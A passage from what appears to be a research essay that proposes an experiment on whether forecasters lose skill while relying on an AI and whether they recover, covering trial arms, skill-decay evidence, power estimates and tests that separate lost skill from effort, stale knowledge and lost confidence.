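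The effect of cheating on the results depends on who cheats. Cheating by people who never had AI help raises their scores and makes the aided group seem to have lost more skill than it has. Cheating by people who have just lost access to the AI makes their loss of skill seem smaller, and if they start cheating after a few weeks, they seem to recover.

Suppose people who lost access to the AI score 0.23 alone, people who never had it score 0.20, and a chatbot scores 0.16. If a fifth of the first group secretly copies the chatbot, the group averages 0.216, and nearly half of the skill loss disappears from the data. The people most dependent on AI may well be the most tempted to copy, so this copying would tend to hide a ratchet.

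Asking people whether they used AI is not enough. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 37 members of the AI group said they had not used the assistant, but the chat records showed that about six of them had sent it at least one message. They had no obvious reason to lie, since they were allowed to use it, but people who had broken a rule against using AI would.

The safest solution is to hold the unassisted tests in a supervised room, on computers without chatbot access. For tests at home, the experimenter could record when people leave the page or paste text, and look for long absences followed by a confident answer. She could also collect forecasts from popular chatbots and check whose answers match them, including the mistakes. A match is only a warning sign, because someone who has worked with an AI for months may have learned to produce similar numbers unaided.

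Artificial tasks offer some protection against participants consulting a chatbot, since it would have no information about an invented legislature. It could still infer the rule if a participant pasted in enough past cases. Limiting the time for each answer and showing the cues as pictures would make this harder, though a participant could photograph the pictures with a phone.

Excluding everyone who looks suspicious could create the same bias as the uneven exclusions in the first fraction experiment. The researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see any scores, and report the results with and without the people it removes.

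## Testing recovery and the feedback loop

A test of the whole ratchet has to follow the same people as they use an AI, lose access to it, forecast alone for a while, and then choose whether to use it again. This section proposes such an experiment. Several of the studies reported here included some of these stages, but none included all of them.

### The proposed protocol

Participants forecast bills in an invented legislature like the one in the previous section. After training and a pretest, the experimenter randomly assigns each person to one of three arms:

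- Never-aided people forecast alone.
- Aided people see the AI's forecast next to each bill.
- Forecast-first people enter their own forecast, then see the AI's and may revise.

Everyone works on the same bills and learns straight away whether each one passed. A forecast counts as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%.

| Weeks | Stage | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Training | Forecast alone, with feedback, until their scores stop improving |
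| 5 | Pretest | Take a test alone; the two AI arms then try an AI that is right 70% of the time |
| 6–13 | Exposure | Work as their arm requires; the AI is now right 85% of the time |
| 14 | Removal | Take a test alone |
| 15–26 | Recovery | Either practise with feedback or stop forecasting, as chance decides |
| 27 | Free choice | Consult the AI as much as they like; it is right 70% of the time again |

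A random third of each arm skips the recovery stage and goes straight from the removal test to free choice. Their choices show how much people rely on the AI before they have had time to recover.

The rule that links a bill's description to its chances of passing has to be hard enough that people can forget it. People won't forget in eight weeks that a governor's support helps a bill, but they may well forget how much it helps when the session is nearly over.

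Aided people never enter a first forecast, so the experimenter can't calculate their reliance by comparing first and final forecasts. She can instead use the random errors she added to the AI's forecasts. If an error raises the AI's forecast by 10 points and people's forecasts come out 8 points higher on average, their reliance is 0.8.

#### What the forecast-first arm adds

The aided and forecast-first arms see the same AI forecasts, but only the forecast-first arm keeps practising. If the aided arm forecasts worse than the forecast-first arm once the AI is removed, lost practice is the likely cause. A gap between the forecast-first and never-aided arms would come from seeing the AI's forecasts. That gap could favour the forecast-first arm, because people may learn from the AI. In Noti and Chen's study, participants' first predictions drifted towards the algorithm's. The experimenter could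 test what people pick up by giving the AI's forecasts a harmless pattern, such as never going below 10%, and checking whether it appears in people's unassisted forecasts.

The experimenter can discourage careless first forecasts by tossing a coin after each question to decide whether she pays for the first forecast or the final one.

An employer might find a forecast on every question too expensive and prefer occasional practice. Meng and Chen recommend quarterly "fire drills" and a cap on reliance. In their simulation, a cap of 0.7 lowered market volatility by 26%, more than any other single rule they tried. But if skill follows their Bayesian rule, neither measure would protect much of it. A manager who stays at the cap ends up with 30% of her full precision, and one who works alone for one day a quarter ends up with less than 2%. Drills might still reveal the loss, even if they can't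 prevent it. Adding an arm in which participants forecast alone for one session a month would show whether people keep more of their skill than the rule predicts.

### Choosing the delays

Research on unused skills gives a rough idea of how much skill people might lose in eight weeks. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 comparisons of people's performance just after training and after a period without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis on studies published up to 1998 but included only skills that involve movement. The table gives the average change in performance, measured in standard deviations.

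| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy of movement skills |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | −1.01 | −0.13 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | −0.75 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | −0.66 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | −0.18 |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 | −1.12 |
| Over a year | −1.27 | −2.51 |

(The first figure for all skills leaves out tests within a day of training, which showed no loss.)

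These are large effects. After more than a year, the average person's performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, which puts her below about 92% of the scores people had just after training. Arthur and colleagues misread this statistic when they write that she performs at less than 92% of her earlier level, which would be a much smaller decline.

The losses in the table follow no smooth curve, although Meng and Chen cite this meta-analysis as confirming that skill decays exponentially. Each row combines different tasks and people, so a row can show a big loss simply because its tasks were easy to forget. Some rows also contain very little data, and the −0.18 for movement skills comes from just two results. Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found no clear linear relationship between skill loss and time, and the average loss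 was only 0.38 across 111 results.

The journal version of Tatel's project, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), has far more data, with 1,344 results from 457 reports, and treats time as continuous. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations with each month of disuse, and after about six and a half months people had lost half of what they gained in training.

At that rate, eight weeks would add about 0.15 standard deviations to the loss, whereas the 29–90 day row suggests a loss of about 0.7. By the usual formula for 80% power, an experiment needs about 32 people per arm to detect a loss of 0.7 and about 700 to detect a loss of 0.15. Experimenters should plan for the smaller loss, because an experiment with 32 people per arm would probably miss it.

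Forecasters might lose more than these movement skills suggest. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones, although they pooled all the delays, so longer delays in the cognitive studies may explain the difference. However, an aided forecaster still reads every bill and sees how it turned out, which should preserve more skill than stopping altogether. Adding a fourth arm in which forecasters take eight weeks off would test this.

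Testing recovery one, four and twelve weeks after the AI help ends seems reasonable. A brief reluctance to work without help should have faded after a week. Twelve weeks is longer than the exposure, so the last test can detect a loss that outlasts the exposure that caused it.

### Practice against the passage of time

During recovery, half of the people in each arm practise twice a week with feedback and the other half stop forecasting. Never-aided people need the same split, because they will also lose skill if they stop.

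Suppose that aided people are right 68% of the time at removal and never-aided people 75%. Twelve weeks later, the results might look like this:

| | Practised | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Never-aided | 75% | 72% |
| Aided | 74% | 66% |

The gap has shrunk from 7 points to 1 among people who practised but is still 6 among those who stopped. Recovery through practice, but not through time alone, is consistent with a loss of skill. If the gap had closed in both groups, the original drop would probably have been a temporary reluctance or a habit of waiting for the AI.

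Each test is also a chance to practise. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn while being tested. People who stop forecasting should therefore take only one follow-up test, after a randomly assigned delay of one, four or twelve weeks. Those who practise can take all three, since a test adds little to their practice. Neither group should get feedback during a test.

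If an experimenter saves money by running the recovery stage only when the aided arm does significantly worse at removal, recovery will look better than it is. Some of the losses that pass the threshold will be large partly by luck, and they will shrink at the next test even if nobody improves. The experimenter can largely avoid this by using half of the removal test to decide whether to continue and the other half as the starting point of the recovery curve.

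### Separating skill from effort, information and confidence

A 7-point gap at removal could have several causes. The experimenter can test for three of them directly.

To test for low effort, the researcher pays a random half of the participants five times the usual rate for the removal test. If the gap is 7 points at the usual rate and 3 at the higher rate, low effort explains about 4 of the 7 points. Each participant should see only one rate, because people who see both may save their effort for the better-paid questions.

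To test for stale knowledge, a researcher can use bills from two invented states. In one state, an election halfway through the exposure stage makes the governor's support matter less, while nothing changes in the other. The AI adjusts immediately, but people who copy it may not notice the change. Before the removal test, a random half of each arm reads a short briefing about the election. If aided people do badly only in the state that changed, and the briefing fixes it, their knowledge was out of date. Stale knowledge can't explain a gap in the unchanged state.

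The briefing should describe what happened without explaining how to forecast. The two are harder to separate with real questions, because finding out what has changed is part of a forecaster's skill. A briefing full of well-chosen precedents could hide the loss of skill that the experiment is meant to detect.

To test for lost confidence, the researcher needs calibration measures, which compare how sure people are with how often they are right. Before the test, she can ask people how many of the next 40 bills they expect to get right. She can also look for forecasts that have moved towards 50%. Someone who gives 65% to bills with an 80% chance of passing and 35% to bills with a 20% chance still knows which bills are more likely to pass, and doubling each forecast's distance from 50% would make them all correct. If this kind of correction removes the aided arm's shortfall, its members have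 become too cautious but still know the rule. No such correction would help someone who gives 65% to both kinds of bill.

Someone who has lost skill should forecast closer to 50%, because she knows less, so caution alone is not evidence against skill loss. The experimenter therefore has to check whether people can still tell bills that are likely to pass from those that aren't, as well as how extreme their forecasts are.

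The test itself may also favour people who never had the AI, because removing the AI's forecast from the screen changes conditions most for those who are used to seeing it. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 2.07 when test conditions differed from training and 0.94 when they stayed the same, though only four results involved changed conditions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Experimenters can make the test fairer by putting a panel of neutral text where the forecast was and giving everyone a few unscored warm-up questions.

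A gap that remains after all these checks is better evidence of lost skill than a simple comparison of scores, but it isn't proof. People may have fallen into a careless method, such as ignoring the last line of each description, that they could drop as soon as someone pointed it out.

### The hysteresis test

The AI's accuracy rises from 70% to 85% for the exposure stage and returns to 70% for free choice. The experimenter produces the weaker version by reversing about 21% of the stronger version's answers at random. The bills must be predictable enough for the AI to reach 85% accuracy.

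When a person and the AI disagree about whether a bill will pass, exactly one of them is right. Over many such disagreements, the one with the better overall record is right more often. A person who has to choose between the two answers should therefore follow the AI only if it is more accurate than she is.

| Stage | AI | Aided person alone | Her best choice | Forecast-first person alone | Her best choice |
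|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 70% | 75% | Work alone | 75% | Work alone |
| End of exposure | 85% | 68% | Copy the AI | 75% | Copy the AI |
| After exposure | 70% | 68% | Copy the AI | 75% | Work alone |

The AI's accuracy is the same at the end as at the start. Copying it would have lowered the aided person's accuracy by 5 points before exposure, but would now raise it by 2, so she has good reason to keep relying on an AI she was right to ignore at the start. The forecast-first person has no such reason, because practice has kept her accuracy at 75%.

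If forecast-first people also rely on the AI more than they did before, they have probably carried over trust from the weeks when it was very good. Suppose average reliance starts at 0.30 in both arms and, after exposure, is 0.45 in the forecast-first arm and 0.70 in the aided arm. Carried-over trust would account for 0.15 of the aided arm's 0.40 rise, and the loss of practice for the other 0.25. The comparison is cleanest among people who went straight from the removal test to free choice, because they have had no time to recover.

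To make this interpretation safer, the experimenter should tell everyone that the AI is now right 70% of the time. Otherwise, people may keep copying it only because they haven't noticed that it got worse. She should also tell a random half of each arm how accurate they are without the AI, and compare the arms within that half. Forecast-first people have spent eight weeks comparing their own answers with the AI's, so they probably know their own accuracy better than aided people do, and this alone could affect how much they rely on the AI.

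Another group could use an AI whose accuracy stays at 70% throughout. If this group's reliance also rises, the increase comes mainly from people getting used to having the AI rather than from the period of high accuracy.

### Whether a loss of skill increases reliance

The hysteresis test can show that people who lost skill rely on the AI more. The feedback claim also requires that they rely on it more *because* they see that they have become less accurate. To test this, the experimenter keeps the AI at 70% and varies what people learn about their own accuracy.

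In the simplest version, the experimenter tells only some participants how accurate they are on their own. An AI-aided participant who learns that she is right 68% of the time alone has a reason to use the AI. One who isn't told may assume she is still right 75% of the time and work alone, which makes her 2 points less accurate than she would be with the AI. If only the informed group relies on the AI more, the feedback loop depends on people getting a score they would rarely see at work.

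The experimenter can measure the response more precisely without lying to participants. She takes each person's last 40 unassisted forecasts, picks ten at random, and reports how many were right, explaining that the ten are a random sample. Among people who got 70% of the 40 right, the reported scores have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so two equally skilled people could easily see scores of six and eight out of ten. Since the difference in their scores is due to chance, a difference in how much such people rely on the AI afterwards must come from the feedback. Everyone should see their full score at the end.

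Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much a person's reliance rises when her score falls. Suppose that eight weeks of full reliance lowers her accuracy by 7 points, that partial reliance lowers it proportionally less, and that each 10-point drop in her reported score increases her reliance by 0.15. If she notices the whole 7-point loss, her reliance rises by about 0.1, which lowers her accuracy by another 0.7 points over the next eight weeks. Each further loss is about a tenth of the one before, so the total levels off at about 7.8 points, and the feedback loop adds little to the first loss.

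Under Meng and Chen's rule, reliance would keep rising as long as the AI looked better, so the same loss would eventually do more damage. One free-choice session can't show whether reliance jumped once or is climbing steadily. The experimenter should therefore extend free choice over several weeks for at least some participants.

A bad score may instead lead some people to practise more, which would make the loop correct itself. The experimenter can detect this by offering optional practice during free choice and recording who takes it.

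### Reading the results

The table shows how to interpret the main patterns. In every row, "loss" means the aided arm has fallen below its pretest level relative to the never-aided arm.

| Result | Most likely interpretation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| No loss at removal | Eight weeks of AI use did not noticeably reduce skill on this task | Whether aided people actually copied the AI, and whether the experiment could have detected a small loss |
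| Loss, then quick recovery | Low effort, a habit, or skill that people easily relearn | Whether people who stopped forecasting recovered as fast as those who practised |
| Loss, then slow recovery | Lost skill, and support for the ratchet's claim about recovery | Pay, briefing and calibration results, and whether people dropped out |
| Recovery while the AI is unavailable, but continued reliance under free choice | Carried-over trust or convenience; the skill itself has returned | Whether reliance falls when people learn both accuracies and earn more for being right |

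The feedback test is needed to determine whether a loss of skill increases reliance, because none of the first three patterns can establish this. A full ratchet would require a drop in accuracy when the AI is removed, slow recovery, and higher reliance among people who learn that their accuracy has fallen.

In the fourth pattern, people are again right 75% of the time on their own but still copy an AI that is right 70% of the time. This is a lasting change but not a ratchet, because they could go back to working alone whenever they liked. They might also be choosing sensibly. Copying takes a few seconds, and if the extra 5 points of accuracy earn only a few cents, many people would rather save the effort. Higher pay for accuracy should persuade them to work alone again.

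The experimenter also has to define "quick" and "slow" before she sees the data. Under the Bayesian rule, with skill fading and returning at 2% a week, eight weeks of copying removes about 15% of a person's precision. Eight weeks of practice then restores only about 15% of that loss, even though the two rates are equal. So slow recovery after a short exposure does not by itself show that people relearn more slowly than they forget. To show that, she would have to estimate and compare both rates.

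### Weeks in a laboratory and years at work

A null result after eight weeks would be weak evidence about effects over a career. An analyst who loses 2% of her precision a month loses about half of it in three years, but less than 4% in eight weeks, which is too little for any affordable experiment to detect.

A laboratory test could also overstate how much skill experienced forecasters would lose. Participants learn the invented legislature in a month, and people may forget a month-old skill faster than one they have used for twenty years. Recruiting experienced forecasters would only partly solve this, because the invented legislature would be new to them too.

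Removing the AI at staggered times, as in Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge, would show whether people lose more after sixteen weeks with it than after four. This is more informative than testing a single length of exposure, but applying the results to five years of use would still mean extrapolating by a factor of sixteen. Research on unused skills can't fill much of that gap, since only 29 of the 493 periods of disuse that Tatel counted were longer than six months.

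The loop also takes time. Eight weeks of exposure and a few weeks of free choice might be enough for one round. If the experiment found that each round was nearly as large as the last, there would be good reason to worry about people who have used AI for years. But nobody could tell from one round whether people at work would stop the process by practicing again, or whether their employers would by then have stopped expecting them to forecast alone.
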